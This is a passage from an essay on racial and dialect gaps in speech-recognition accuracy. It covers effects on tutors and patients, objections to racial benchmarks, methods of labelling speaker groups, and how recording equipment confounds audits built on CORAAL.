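The changes people make to their speech also affect how a company should measure its errors. A Gulf Coast participant described putting on a "white voice" for Siri. If many people do this, the recordings a company collects from its own users contain speech already altered to suit the system, and nothing from people who gave up on it. Error rates from such recordings would understate the gap, which is a good reason to test on people talking as they normally do. Recruiting them may not be difficult, since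 about three quarters of the people Liang and Wassink surveyed said they would contribute voice samples, though one made clear that she expected pay.

### What the errors cost tutors and patients

The tutoring study gives the clearest evidence that transcription errors change a result that matters to someone. The tutors work for a nonprofit that teaches students in low-income schools online. Whisper transcribes each session, and a second program looks for "talk moves", things good teachers say to make students think, such as asking them to explain their reasoning. Coaches see how often each tutor uses them.

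To check the system, Ezema and colleagues had experts mark the talk moves in 7,292 utterances by 13 Black and 13 white tutors. They then ran the program on human transcripts of those utterances and on Whisper's transcripts:

| Share of utterances with a talk move | Black tutors | White tutors | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' marking | 27.1% | 23.3% | 3.8 points |
| Program, from human transcripts | 25.5% | 22.2% | 3.3 points |
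| Program, from Whisper's transcripts | 20.2% | 19.8% | 0.4 points |

The Black tutors used more talk moves than the white tutors, and the program detected this when it had accurate transcripts. With Whisper's transcripts, it missed talk moves by both groups, but about twice as many by the Black tutors, and the measured difference almost disappeared. Since the same program produced both results, the transcripts must have caused the change.

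The evidence for the Black tutors' original lead is weaker. The difference in the experts' marking fell just short of statistical significance, which is unsurprising with 26 tutors. The difference in the program's scores was significant when it used human transcripts and not when it used Whisper's, but that change doesn't by itself show that the two results differ reliably. The shrinking lead fits the other findings, though, because the program's accuracy also fell further for the Black tutors than for the white tutors.

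The harm to these tutors is limited for now because the nonprofit uses the counts for coaching, not to evaluate anyone. But an employer who used the same counts to decide on promotions or contracts would undervalue its Black tutors, and neither the employer nor the tutors would know. Testing the talk-move program on human transcripts would not reveal the problem.

In healthcare the stakes could be higher, but the evidence is weaker. Zolnoori, Vergez and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding disparities*, recorded patients talking with visiting nurses in New York City. They hope software can use such recordings to spot risks missing from patients' medical records, so transcription errors could affect which patients the software flags. Amazon's general service had median error rates of 50% for Black patients and 33% for white patients. Its medical service, which Amazon trained on medical vocabulary,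 did slightly worse for both, at 54% and 37%. Whisper's medians were 75% and 72%, a difference that could easily be chance, but both rates are too high for their similarity to be reassuring.

Although the study recruited 35 Black and white patients, the researchers scored the speech of only ten, five from each group. They chose the longest recordings with active patients and little background noise. Their significance tests compared 860 utterances, but utterances from one person resemble each other, and a single patient who mumbled could shift the results for a group of five. The gap is consistent with the larger studies, but on its own it is weak evidence about Black and white patients in general.

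Error rates for medical names, the words that matter most for safety, were higher for the white patients than for the Black patients. The recordings contained 21 such names, including Tylenol and Xanax, and Amazon's general service got 13 of them wrong. Twenty-one names are far too few to show that white patients are worse off, but the result is a reason not to assume that a gap in overall errors means a gap in dangerous errors. Zolnoori and colleagues write that transcription errors could lead to misdiagnosis or the wrong treatment, but they did not look for cases in which this happened.

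The third premise holds in a modest form. Errors cost some people time, effort and confidence, and in one real system they hid good work by Black tutors. None of these studies traced a transcription error to a lost job or a wrong diagnosis. The case for racial benchmarks doesn't depend on such evidence, because testing takes little effort compared with most ways of preventing harm. The 2020 audit, for example, used fewer than 20 hours of speech.

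### Objection: larger models will fix it

The most accurate of the nine recent models that Ginjala and colleagues tested still made about three times as many errors for Black speakers as for white speakers. Training bigger models on more speech has improved accuracy on standard tests for years, and many engineers expect it to shrink these gaps too, but this result gives some reason for doubt.

The evidence so far doesn't show that scale closes the gap. Metzger and colleagues tested 16 systems and found that accent gaps did not reliably narrow over four years, and Mojarad and Tang leave open whether more data will shrink the remaining gap for African American English. Metzger and colleagues don't think the speech missing from current collections will turn up on its own as they grow, because the people who build them count what is easy to count, such as hours, talks and languages. Adding languages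 doesn't necessarily add varieties of English. The builders of FLEURS, a widely used multilingual test, recruited "native" speakers for each language, and its English appears to be Mainstream US English.

Adding the missing speech deliberately seems to work better. Ezema and colleagues trained Whisper further on about 8,000 utterances from Black tutors and the same number from white tutors. The error rate fell from 44% to 35% for the Black tutors and from 32% to 28% for the white tutors, so the gap shrank from 12 points to 7. The talk-move program's accuracy also improved for the Black tutors and did not change for the white tutors. The added speech was a tiny amount compared with the 680,000 hours Whisper was first trained on.

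Even if the optimists expect the racial gap to shrink, someone still has to run a racial benchmark to find out whether it does. If the gap disappears, companies can spend their effort elsewhere.

### Objection: race is a crude stand-in for dialect

If the systems' errors come from dialect, sorting speakers by race puts people who speak very differently into one group. It also leaves out white speakers whose speech the systems transcribe poorly for similar reasons, such as people in Appalachia, and it doesn't show engineers what to fix. The best evidence for this objection comes from Rochester, where the 2020 audit's Black speakers used little African American English and had error rates close to those of white Californians.

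The objection is right about causes. Engineers need to know that a system fails when speakers leave out "is" or drop final consonants, and measuring a racial gap doesn't identify those causes. But a benchmark also has to show whom the errors affect, and race matters in its own right for that purpose. Discrimination law protects people by race, and dialect has entered that law through race. In 1979 a federal court in Michigan ruled against a school district that had not taken account of the home dialect of a group of Black children. Mengesha and colleagues describe how the school had wrongly placed 11 children in special education because teachers and tests misjudged their English.

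Some of the errors that Black users report have nothing to do with dialect. Three people in the diary study said voice technology failed on particular names, and a Gulf Coast participant in Liang and Wassink's survey said Siri called the wrong person when she asked it to call friends whose names had Black cultural roots. A Black speaker of Mainstream US English could have the same trouble. A test limited to the features of African American English would miss these errors, because linguists' lists of dialect features don't include names.

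Dialect is also hard to define. Mengesha and colleagues adopt a definition of African American Vernacular English as any language that African Americans speak, while Zolnoori and colleagues cite an estimate that nearly 80% of Black Americans speak it. Researchers who disagree about who speaks the dialect will also disagree about whom to include in the test. Measuring dialect density avoids this problem, but a trained linguist has to listen to every recording, and Koenecke and colleagues did this for only 150 of their 2,141 snippets from Black speakers.

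The objection does expose a weakness in a benchmark that records only race. The gap with Sacramento would be about 2 points if the benchmark's Black speakers resembled the Rochester group, but about 20 if they resembled the Princeville group. A company could pass, perhaps without meaning to, by recruiting Black speakers who used little of the dialect. Testing dialect as well as race would let readers see when this explained a small racial gap.

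### Objection: a published test gets trained on

CORAAL's interviews and transcripts are public, so any company can train on them, deliberately or by accident. A system trained on the test recordings will do well on them, so the benchmark would show a small racial gap even if the system had not improved for other Black speakers. That could be worse than having no test, because buyers would trust the result.

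Ezema and colleagues kept their test utterances out of the data they used to train Whisper further, but they don't describe excluding other recordings of the same tutors. If the same tutors appeared in both sets, Whisper may have partly learned how they speak, and the improvement from 44% to 35% would overstate what a new Black tutor could expect.

Developers can train on the recordings in any public benchmark, including the audiobook and telephone tests that companies use to advertise their systems, but nobody treats this as a reason to stop measuring accuracy. Testers usually respond by keeping some recordings private or recording new speakers from time to time. Metzger and colleagues used a cheaper method, choosing collections on which the developers had not reported results. This lowers the risk but does not remove it, because a developer can train on recordings without using them as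 a test.

Training on this speech also has an upside, since the critics have been asking companies to include more African American English in their training data. A company that trained on CORAAL to improve its score would probably make its system better for people who speak like those in the interviews. It would need a test on different people to measure the improvement.

### Objection: a score changes nothing without a duty to act

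Companies have had public evidence of a racial gap since March 2020. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares 1,901 AI incidents with companies' own disclosures, lists the 2020 audit as an example of a missed risk. It reports that Amazon, Apple, Alphabet, IBM and Microsoft did not disclose the problem before or after the audit. They may have worked on the problem without disclosing it, but the lack of disclosure suggests that publishing a bad result puts little pressure on companies to talk about it.

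OpenAI tested Whisper on Black speakers using CORAAL, though no law required it to. But it was free to choose the form of the test, and nobody can calculate a racial gap from the one it chose. Voluntary testing leaves that choice to the company that a bad result would hurt most.

This is the strongest of the four objections. A benchmark alone will not make companies improve their systems, but it is still useful because some people can act on a score without any new law. Ezema and colleagues recommended that the tutoring nonprofit replace the standard Whisper with their retrained version and tell coaches that the counts were less accurate for Black tutors. Both recommendations depended on error rates by race. A hospital choosing between Amazon's two services could also use separate figures for Black and white patients.

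The figures have to be current, and those from the 2020 audit no longer are. In a poster about the audit, Koenecke called for regular assessments of progress on fairness, with public results. Koenecke also suggested learning from technical and regulatory progress in computer vision, the field that includes face recognition.

A duty to act would depend on a benchmark. A law that required speech recognition to work equally well for Black and white speakers would mean little until someone had settled which speakers to record, what they should say and how large a gap breaks the rule. Similarly, a hospital that wanted to write a maximum racial gap into its contract with a transcription supplier would first need a test that both sides accepted.

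## Choosing which groups to compare

To compare groups, a benchmark needs a label for every speaker. Speakers can choose their own labels, other people can assign labels after watching or listening to them, or software can sort the voices. These methods put the same people into different groups, so the choice of method affects the size of the measured gap.

### Self-reported race or ethnicity

The simplest way to label speakers is to have them choose their own labels on a form. *Towards measuring fairness in speech recognition* (Veliche, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes how Meta built Fair-Speech this way. Meta paid 593 people in the United States to record voice commands and asked them for their ethnicity, gender, age, income band and first language. Asking is better than having a stranger guess someone's ethnicity from a video, because the guess can easily be wrong.

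But race is only a rough guide to how someone talks, as the difference between Rochester and Princeville showed. *Automatic Dialect Density Estimation for African American English* (Johnson, Everson and colleagues, 2022) added two places to the three in CORAAL that the 2020 audit scored. The average dialect density was 0.141 in Valdosta, Georgia, but only 0.042 on the Lower East Side of Manhattan.

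Places with similar dialect densities can differ in the kind of features people use. Rochester's average was close to the Lower East Side's, but nearly nine in ten features in Rochester involved pronunciation, while more than half on the Lower East Side involved grammar. The kind matters because a missing "is" raises the error rate much more than a dropped consonant does. Some of the difference may come from the scorers, since the 2020 audit team scored Rochester and Johnson and colleagues scored the Lower East Side.

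Broad categories can also hide differences between the groups inside them. Veliche and Fung (2023), in *Improving Fairness and Robustness in End-to-End Speech Recognition through unsupervised clustering*, tested a Meta recogniser on voice commands from 867 people. The word error rate was 6.4% for East Asian speakers and 8.7% for both South Asian and Southeast Asian speakers. Pooling the three groups by their number of recordings gives about 7.6%, which hides this gap. Black speakers also had a rate of 8.7%, so a benchmark with one "Asian" category would miss that the system served South Asian and Southeast Asian speakers about as badly as Black speakers.

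Narrower categories solve that problem but leave fewer people in each. Fair-Speech has 180 Black speakers but only 22 Native Hawaiian or other Pacific Islander speakers and 17 Middle Eastern or North African speakers, too few for a reliable error rate for either group.

### Skin tone in Casual Conversations

Meta has also tested speech recognition by skin tone, using a video collection called Casual Conversations. Hazirbas, Bitton and colleagues built it mainly to test computer vision (*Towards Measuring Fairness in AI*, 2021). They recorded about fifteen one-minute videos of each of 3,011 paid actors in Atlanta, Houston, Miami, New Orleans and Richmond. The actors gave their own age and gender. The researchers avoided ethnicity labels because they considered them subjective and thought raters might be biased.

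Eight raters instead judged each person's skin on the Fitzpatrick scale, which has six types, from pale skin that always burns (I) to very dark skin that never burns (VI). Each person's label was the type with the most votes, and a vote counted half if the rater was unsure. Hazirbas and colleagues acknowledge that the scale is a poor fit for this purpose. Three of its types cover white skin, two cover brown skin and only one covers black skin.

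For *Towards Measuring Fairness in Speech Recognition* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), Meta had people transcribe all 846 hours. After removing interviewers and other voices, the researchers had 573 hours of the participants' own speech. They ran four recognisers on it:

| Word error rate, by training data | Women | Men | I | II | III | IV | V | VI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audiobooks | 31.8% | 37.1% | 27.5% | 30.9% | 34.6% | 34.0% | 37.5% | 37.2% |
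| 14,000 hours of social media video | 11.9% | 16.3% | 11.2% | 13.1% | 14.0% | 13.7% | 15.0% | 14.8% |
| Over 2 million hours of video | 8.5% | 11.3% | 7.8% | 9.3% | 10.4% | 9.9% | 10.1% | 10.0% |
| Over 2 million hours, larger model | 7.5% | 9.9% | 6.9% | 8.3% | 9.0% | 8.4% | 8.9% | 8.8% |

The gender gap was statistically significant for every model. Some differences between skin types were also significant, and people with the lightest skin always had the lowest error rate. But the two models with the most training data did worst on skin type III, not on the darkest skin. With the larger of them, the gap between men and women (2.4 points) was slightly bigger than the largest gap between skin types (2.1 points).

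Someone who saw only these results could conclude that gender matters at least as much as race, the opposite of what the 2020 audit found. Skin tone may be a poor guide to dialect. A Black American from Atlanta and an immigrant from southern India could have the same skin type but speak very differently. The actors may also have used less dialect than the people in CORAAL's interviews. Casual Conversations has no race labels, so nobody can compute the racial gap on the same recordings.

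The ranking of skin types by error rate also changed with the data used for testing. The model trained on 14,000 hours of video did worst on type V across the full collection, but on a 295-hour test portion of that collection, it did better on type V than on any type except I. This could happen if the error rates depended mostly on which people were in each group.

Liu and colleagues themselves call skin tone "a purely visual characteristic" and "suboptimal" for measuring speech. They say they used it because the labels already existed and might correlate with something that matters. That was reasonable for a first look at a collection that already had the labels, but it isn't a good reason to use skin tone in a new speech benchmark.

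### Dialect features counted by linguists

If dialect causes many of the errors, the most direct label is a count of dialect features. It applies to white speakers as well as Black ones, and it gives each person a number instead of a category. But counting by hand takes a lot of work, and Johnson and colleagues had hand scores for only about three hours of speech from 65 people.

The count is also less reliable for pronunciation than for grammar. In the five-system study by Mojarad and Tang, the two people who coded dropped consonants agreed only 60% of the time. Their kappa score, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.18, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. Dropping a consonant is partly a matter of degree, so coders can reasonably disagree about a very faint "t".

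CORAAL's transcripts keep the speaker's grammar, which makes missing verbs easier to spot. Mojarad and Tang trained a language model to find where speakers had left out "is" or "are", and it made one mistake in 300 test examples. This makes grammatical features easy to count if someone has first made an accurate transcript without correcting the dialect.

Johnson and colleagues tried to estimate dialect density without a human transcript, using features of the sound and the output of a speech recogniser. Their program's estimates correlated with the human scores at 0.68 on average, so they accounted for a little under half of the variation between recordings.

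That might be good enough for finding dialect speech in a large collection, but it would be a bad label for a benchmark. The program's most useful clue was how much the recogniser's transcript differed from mainstream English, and a transcript can differ because the speaker used dialect or because the recogniser made mistakes. Speakers whose words were transcribed wrongly would therefore tend to get higher dialect scores, and a benchmark using those scores would show a link between dialect and errors partly because of how the label was made.

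### Accents in speakers' own words

Speakers can also describe their own accents. Common Voice, run by the nonprofit Mozilla, used to offer volunteers a fixed list of accents. In mid-2022 it added a box where they could describe their accent in their own words. Mozilla told them that where they had lived and what other languages they spoke could shape their accent.

In *Common Voice and Accent Choice*, Reid and Williams (2023) examined 14,822 accent entries from the English part of Common Voice. After merging different wordings of the same accent, they had 164 distinct accents, only 16 of them from Mozilla's list. About two-thirds of the descriptions were geographical. Others gave the accent's strength ("tinge"), the speaker's first language, or a social style ("educated").

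These labels give more detail than a list of countries, and the speakers describe their own accents. But most labels have too few speakers for a benchmark to calculate a useful error rate. Seventeen people described their accent as Midwestern, six as Southern and two as London. Nobody checks the descriptions, and the preset list probably influences what people write. Two neighbours who talk alike might write "American" and "Southern with a drawl", and end up in different groups.

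Some speakers don't report their accent. In *CASPER* (2025), a collection of spontaneous conversations, the accent was missing for 30 of 208 participants. If such speakers talk differently from the rest, excluding them would bias the comparison.

Researchers have to standardize speakers' descriptions of their own accents before they can compare groups. For the Edinburgh corpus of video calls, Sanabria and colleagues had a linguist change "Scottish (Fife)" to "Scottish English". Where a speaker had written only "fluent", the linguist chose a label from the person's background. The researchers say the resulting labels are "not definitive". Reid and Williams looked at 12 open speech collections and found that none used a standard system of accent codes and five recorded nothing about accent.

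### Groups found by machine

A company with millions of customers usually doesn't know their race or accent. In *Toward Fairness in Speech Recognition*, Dheram, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2022) tried two ways to work around this, using anonymised recordings from Amazon's voice assistant.

The first method grouped speakers by location. The researchers estimated each speaker's ZIP code from the device and looked for ZIP codes where at least 75% of residents belonged to one census category. They tried several categories and kept the one with the lowest recogniser confidence, which the paper doesn't name. The error rate for speakers in that category's 431 ZIP codes was 41.7% higher than for everyone else.

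The second method used only voices:

1. A neural network turned the opening word of each command, the one that wakes the assistant, into a list of numbers describing the voice.
2. The researchers averaged the numbers for each speaker.
3. A clustering program sorted the speakers into 50 groups with similar voices.
4. The researchers ranked the groups by how confident the recogniser was in its transcripts, and treated the lowest 10% of the groups as poorly served.

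The poorly served speakers had an error rate 65% higher than the others and made up 10% of the population, compared with 0.8% for the group chosen by ZIP code. Dheram and colleagues conclude that the automatic method is better at finding disparities. It does find more people whom the system serves badly, but the gap is larger partly because the researchers picked the groups by a score that predicts errors. They also used different recordings for the two methods.

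The automatic method also doesn't identify who is in the group. Its members could be Black speakers, children or people with deep voices. When Veliche and Fung sorted voices in a similar way, the clearest divisions were between men and women, while ethnic and regional groups often overlapped. A benchmark built on voice clusters might therefore measure something close to gender again.

Clusters can still help in training. Veliche and Fung gave their recogniser each recording's cluster number as an extra input, and the error rate fell for every ethnic group. But the drop was about a third of a percentage point for both Black and white speakers, so the gap between them stayed at 2.5 points.

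The ZIP code method has the opposite problem, since its labels are clear but often don't fit the person. Amazon's team tried to close the gap by training on more speech from the 431 ZIP codes, and separately by giving the recogniser each speaker's group label. Each change helped, but combining them brought no further gain. To find out why, the team trained a program to recognise the group by sound. It classified only 40% of the extra recordings from those ZIP codes as belonging to the group, so many people there apparently don't talk the way their neighbourhood's label suggests.

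### Google's dialect classifier

Google went further and trained a classifier to detect African American English directly. *Improving Speech Recognition for African American English with Audio Classification* (Garg, Huo and colleagues, 2023) used about 20 hours of CORAAL and 23 hours of YouTube videos as examples of the dialect, and mainstream YouTube speech and American recordings from Common Voice as the contrast. The classifier scores each recording from 0 to 1. The researchers counted scores of 0.7 or more as African American English and scores below 0.4 as other English.

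They then ran the classifier on a huge store of voice searches. To improve its choices, they looked at recordings from Southern regions where the dialect is common and from the 70 largest metropolitan areas. A larger recogniser transcribed the resulting 8.4 million recordings, and the researchers used them to train Google's recogniser further.

After the extra training, the word error rate on Southern speech classified as African American English fell from 6.5% to 6.0%, while the rate on mainstream speech stayed at 5.2%. The relative gap shrank from 25% to 15.4%, a reduction the paper gives as 38.9% in its text and 38.5% in its abstract. The absolute gap shrank from 1.3 percentage points to 0.8. On recordings from the large metropolitan areas, the relative gap shrank by only 15.1%.

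How much to trust these results depends on the classifier's precision and recall. Precision is the share of recordings labelled as African American English that really are, and recall is the share of all African American English recordings that the classifier finds.

| Voice searches with human labels | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Full set | 79.4% | 30.6% |
| 200 checked recordings, used to choose the cutoffs | 84.7% | 37.1% |
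| 100 other checked recordings | 89.0% | 94.7% |

Garg and colleagues emphasise the last row, but it comes from the smallest test. On the full set, the classifier missed about seven in ten of the African American English recordings.

When a classifier sorts recordings by dialect, its mistakes can make the gap in error rates look smaller than it is. Suppose a benchmark has 10,000 recordings of equal length, 1,000 of them in African American English, and a speech recognizer's true error rate is 10% on those and 5% on the rest. A classifier with 80% precision and 30% recall finds 300 of the 1,000 and adds 75 others by mistake. The error rate for the group it labels African American English is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 5%, or 9%. The other group now includes the 700 recordings the classifier missed, which raises its error rate to about 5.4%. The measured gap is therefore 3.6 percentage points instead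 of 5.

That calculation assumes the mistakes are random. If the classifier mostly finds people who use the dialect heavily, the gap could look larger than it is for the average speaker. The classifier might also have learned to distinguish interviews, which make up CORAAL, from sentences read aloud, which make up Common Voice. The YouTube examples, which covered both kinds of English, should have reduced this risk.

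The more serious problem is that the researchers used the same classifier to choose both the training and test recordings. The recogniser may have improved only for speakers the classifier can identify, and this test would not show that. Garg and colleagues recommend trying test sets that the classifier did not select. Such a classifier is a sensible way to find more training data, where a wrong label does limited damage, but people should check the labels in a benchmark.

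### Crossed groups

Comparing groups by a single label can mislead when the groups differ in other ways. In Fair-Speech, for instance, more of the men than of the women are Black, and Herron and colleagues found no broad gender gap once they compared men and women who matched on the other labels. The usual remedy is to cross the labels, for example by comparing Black women aged 31 to 45 with white women of the same age. But this can create many groups. Crossing Fair-Speech's 7 ethnicities, 2 genders and 4 age bands gives 56.

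| Labels crossed | Number of groups | Average speakers per group, out of 593 |
|---|---|---|
| Ethnicity | 7 | 85 |
| + gender | 14 | 42 |
| + age band | 56 | 11 |
| + income band | 168 | 3.5 |
| + native or non-native English | 336 | 1.8 |

The average overstates how many speakers the smaller groups have for each combination of gender and age. Across the eight combinations, the 17 Middle Eastern or North African speakers average about two each, while the 180 Black speakers average 22 or 23.

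Herron and colleagues give a formula for the number of speakers, n, that each of two groups needs:

n > 2 × (z_α + z_β)² × σ² / δ²

Here δ is the gap that the researchers want to be able to detect, and σ is the standard deviation of error rates from one speaker to the next. The two z values depend on how much risk of a false alarm or a missed gap the researchers will accept. Herron and colleagues take a gap of 10 points, a standard deviation of 15 points, 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting a real gap, and get about 35 speakers per group. (They describe a one-sided test, for which the formula gives 28. A two-sided test gives 35.)

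Comparing 56 groups with 35 speakers each would take 1,960 speakers, more than three times as many as Fair-Speech has. Detecting a gap of 5 points instead of 10 would take four times as many speakers, about 141 per group, because the number needed is inversely proportional to the square of the gap. Recording each person for longer helps only a little, since it doesn't reduce the real differences between people.

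Herron and colleagues suggest merging groups when there is little reason to separate them. Voices change little in middle age, so several adult age bands can be combined. They also accept an "other" category for very small groups, though this hides what is distinctive about each. Merging all four age bands in Fair-Speech leaves 14 groups, but its 63 Hispanic speakers are still too few to provide 35 men and 35 women.

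A benchmark designed for a narrower question needs far fewer speakers. Comparing Black and white men and women takes four groups, which means 140 speakers at 35 per group, or about 560 if the test has to detect a 5-point gap. Dialect doesn't need separate groups, because linguists can score each speaker's dialect density and researchers can then estimate how errors rise with it across all speakers, including white ones.

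### Privacy and systems that guess race

Developers could also use recordings labelled by race to train software to guess race from a voice. Reid and Williams raise the same worry about accents. Police could use an accent classifier to pick out suspects, and call centres, which already infer callers' emotions, could also infer their social background. Reid and Williams published their accent categories anyway because they judged that the benefit to fairness testing outweighed the risk.

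Meta's licences for Casual Conversations and Fair-Speech address this by letting researchers compare error rates by label but forbidding them to build models that predict the labels. The licences bind only those who accept them, though, and general-purpose systems can already predict some of these labels. Elobaid (2026), in *Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models*, asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to identify speakers' gender from recordings in the second version of Casual Conversations. It was right 99.6% of the time, but it guessed age to within five years only 36% of the time. Elobaid didn't ask the models to guess race from voices.

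Using Google's dialect classifier is closer to guessing race, because many people would treat a high score as a sign that the speaker is Black. A company that keeps such scores for individual customers has created sensitive information that those customers never gave it.

Privacy rules can also prevent companies from looking for accuracy gaps among their own users. Veliche and Fung write that Meta did not allow them to use ZIP codes or to extract voice profiles from recordings made with its assistant. Herron and colleagues note that some countries forbid the analysis of ethnic minorities, citing a 1978 French law. Such rules would make it hard to copy an American racial benchmark in those countries.

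In the United States, a benchmark avoids most of the privacy problem because it needs labels for only a few hundred people, who can agree to take part and be paid. The company can test its recogniser on their recordings without knowing or guessing any customer's race.

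## Recording speech that can be compared

The choice of microphone alone can produce a gap in measured error rates between groups. In an invented example, a recogniser gets 15% of Black speakers' words wrong and 10% of white speakers' words wrong when everyone uses the same good microphone, and an old microphone adds 10 points to anyone's error rate. If only the Black speakers use the old microphone, the measured gap is 15 points, three times the real one. If only the white speakers use it, they appear to have the higher error rate, by 5 points. Statistical correction can't reliably undo this, because nobody from either group was recorded on the other group's microphone. If half of each group uses each microphone, the measured gap is the correct 5 points.

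The same applies to anything else that changes the error rate, including the room, the task, the topic and the interviewer. Researchers have rarely controlled all of these, because they mostly reuse recordings that linguists made for other purposes.

### Princeville on cassette and on film

CORAAL, the source of the 2020 audit's Black speakers, combines interviews that different teams recorded over half a century. Mojarad and Tang list the recording dates, and the table adds the dialect densities from the 2020 audit and from Johnson and colleagues:

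| Site | Recorded | Equipment | Average dialect density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington, older interviews | 1968–69 | Reel-to-reel tape | not scored |
| Princeville | 2003–04 | Cassette | 0.19 |
| Lower East Side, New York | 2008–09 | Digital, no separate microphone for the interviewee | 0.042 |
| Washington, newer interviews | 2015–17 | Digital | 0.088 |
| Rochester | 2016–17 | Digital | 0.047 |
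| Atlanta | 2017–18 | Digital | not scored |
| Valdosta, Georgia | 2017–19 | Digital | 0.141 |

In *Reexamining Racial Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Performance*, Li, Cohen and Pakhomov tested whether the recording equipment mattered. They ran Whisper large-v2 on these seven sets of interviews, using only clear passages where the interviewee spoke alone. Whisper did considerably worse on the Lower East Side set and the two sets recorded on tape than on the other four.

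Dialect density doesn't easily explain the Lower East Side result, since speakers there had the lowest density of any site that linguists scored. Valdosta had the second highest, yet Whisper's error rates there and in Atlanta were only 25% to 27%. Dialect may still explain part of the Lower East Side result, because the speakers' dialect features were mostly grammatical, the kind that harms recognition more. But the missing microphone is at least as likely a cause.

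Princeville had the highest error rate, 56%. Its residents also talk about everyday topics in the documentary *This Side of the River*, which the filmmakers recorded with professional digital equipment. Li and colleagues took 316 utterances by the town's Black residents from the film. Whisper's error rate on them was 29%, about half its rate on the cassettes and close to its rates in Georgia.

The researchers go too far in treating the equipment as the only major difference between the film and the interviews. Filmmakers pick people who speak well on camera and cut the passages where they mumble, and people may talk more formally in front of a film crew. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't test speaking style. A better test would copy the film's soundtrack onto a cassette, digitise it again and rerun Whisper. The speakers and the words would be identical, so any extra errors would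 come from the tape.

Princeville's language is unusual too. The researchers trained a small language model on each site's transcripts and used perplexity to measure how well it predicted the other sites' transcripts, letter by letter. Perplexity was between 9 and 14 for Princeville and between 7 and 8 for Rochester, depending on which site supplied the training text (lower is better). Worn cassettes are unlikely to explain this difference, because people wrote the transcripts. So in CORAAL the least predictable language comes with some of the poorest sound, and a high error rate in Princeville could reflect either. Li and colleagues call this "confounding by provenance", meaning that a recording's origin determines both the dialect and the equipment.

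### Training on CORAAL made the film much worse

Li and colleagues also fine-tuned Whisper, training it further on about 75,000 utterances from CORAAL. They adjusted only the decoder, which writes the text, and left the encoder, which processes sound, unchanged.

| Word error rate | Original Whisper | Fine-tuned on CORAAL |
|---|---|---|
| Other CORAAL utterances, average | 34% | 27% |
| Princeville documentary | 29% | 82% |

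The researchers had expected the fine-tuned version to do better on the film. Because only the decoder changed, the extra errors must have arisen as it turned the encoder's output into text. The paper doesn't break the errors down by type, but they could be insertions, since Whisper sometimes writes words that nobody spoke. With only 316 utterances, a few transcripts with many inserted words could raise the error rate a great deal.

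Even the improvement on CORAAL may be overstated. The researchers describe splitting the data into training and test sets by utterance rather than by speaker, so Whisper had probably already trained on other speech by the people in the test set.

A company that fine-tuned a recogniser this way and published only its CORAAL score would report progress, even though someone from Princeville speaking into a good microphone could get a nearly useless transcript. Ezema and colleagues had better results from training Whisper on Black tutors' speech, but they too tested it on the same kind of recordings. To find out whether such training helps Black speakers in general, we need a benchmark with recordings from a source the developers didn't train on, with different speakers and equipment.

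### What remains of the 2020 audit

The audit's Princeville figures are now weak evidence about dialect. The town's median error rate was 20 points above Sacramento's. If the cassettes raised the 2019 systems' error rates only half as much as the comparison with the film suggests, they would account for about 13 of those points. Sound quality may also explain part of the link between dialect density and errors, and part of the gap on the matched phrases.

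The 11-point difference between Washington and Rochester is much more reliable, because interviewers recorded both sets digitally. The *CORAAL User Guide* (Kendall and Farrington, 2018) dates the Washington interviews from July 2015 to December 2017 and the Rochester ones from 2016 to 2017, so they were close in time, although the audit dates both sets to 2016.

The recording conditions weren't identical. Sharese King did all the Rochester interviews, often in people's homes, with a small recorder and an external microphone. Two other interviewers recorded the Washington speakers. These differences in recording seem unlikely to have caused an 11-point gap, but nobody has ruled it out.

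The audit's racial gap also remains when Princeville is excluded, as the comparison of Washington with Sacramento showed. Studies that recorded both groups in much the same way have found gaps, including *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems*, which had four speakers per group, and Ezema and colleagues' study of tutors. Old cassettes therefore don't explain the whole racial gap, but the audit's 16-point average probably includes some error that better recordings would have removed.

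### Reading, commands and conversation

Even with equal equipment, a study has to decide what people should say. If everyone reads the same words, as in the Pacific Northwest study, the wording can't explain a gap between groups, and the reference transcript is mostly written in advance. But a text in Mainstream US English never omits "is" or uses habitual "be", so a system that fails badly on both could still pass. Reading aloud also depends on schooling and practice, so if one group stumbles over the text more often, the test will partly measure how well people read.

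Prompted commands let speakers choose their own words. Given the prompt "ask your phone to play a song you like", one person might say "play some Beyoncé" while another asks for a song by its title. These recordings are the right material for testing a voice assistant, but they are less useful for predicting how well a system would transcribe a job interview or a nurse's visit, because commands are short and follow a few familiar patterns.

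Free conversation includes the grammar and relaxed pronunciation that the other two leave out, but the groups don't say the same things. CORAAL's Princeville interviews covered Hurricane Floyd, which flooded much of the town in 1999, while the Rochester interviews included questions about how people there sound. One topic's names and vocabulary may be harder to recognise than another's. Testers can reduce this problem by asking both groups the same questions, though the answers may still differ.

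Conversations also have to be long enough to contain the features that cause errors. At the average rates in the 2020 audit, a speaker would say roughly 2,500 words in 15 minutes and use around 25 grammatical features of the dialect. That is enough to study grammar in general, but not any one construction. Martin and Tang found only 376 usable examples of habitual "be" in CORAAL, which held about 1.1 million words by 2018. At that rate, 15 minutes of speech would contain fewer than one on average. Questions about routines, such as what a family does on Sundays, should draw out more, since habitual "be" describes repeated actions.

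A good benchmark would have the same people do all three tasks on the same equipment. If the racial gap were much larger in conversation than in reading, that would suggest that grammar and casual speech were adding to the errors.

In most of CORAAL's newer Washington interviews, people also read two passages and a word list aloud. Kendall and Farrington left these readings out of the public collection, but say researchers may be able to get such material on request. Anyone who obtained the readings could compare how well a recogniser transcribes the same person reading and talking, without recording anyone new.

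### Talking to an interviewer

People also change how they talk depending on who is listening. Linguists want to know how people talk when nobody is studying them, but can find out only by studying them, a problem the linguist William Labov called the observer's paradox. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (2026), which tests chatbots on CORAAL's conversations, warns that speakers may shift towards standard English when the interviewer is a stranger or is not African American. The researchers therefore kept only interviews in which an African American interviewer had a close relationship with the speaker. Of CORAAL's more than 220 interviews, 48 qualified, and none of those came from Princeville.

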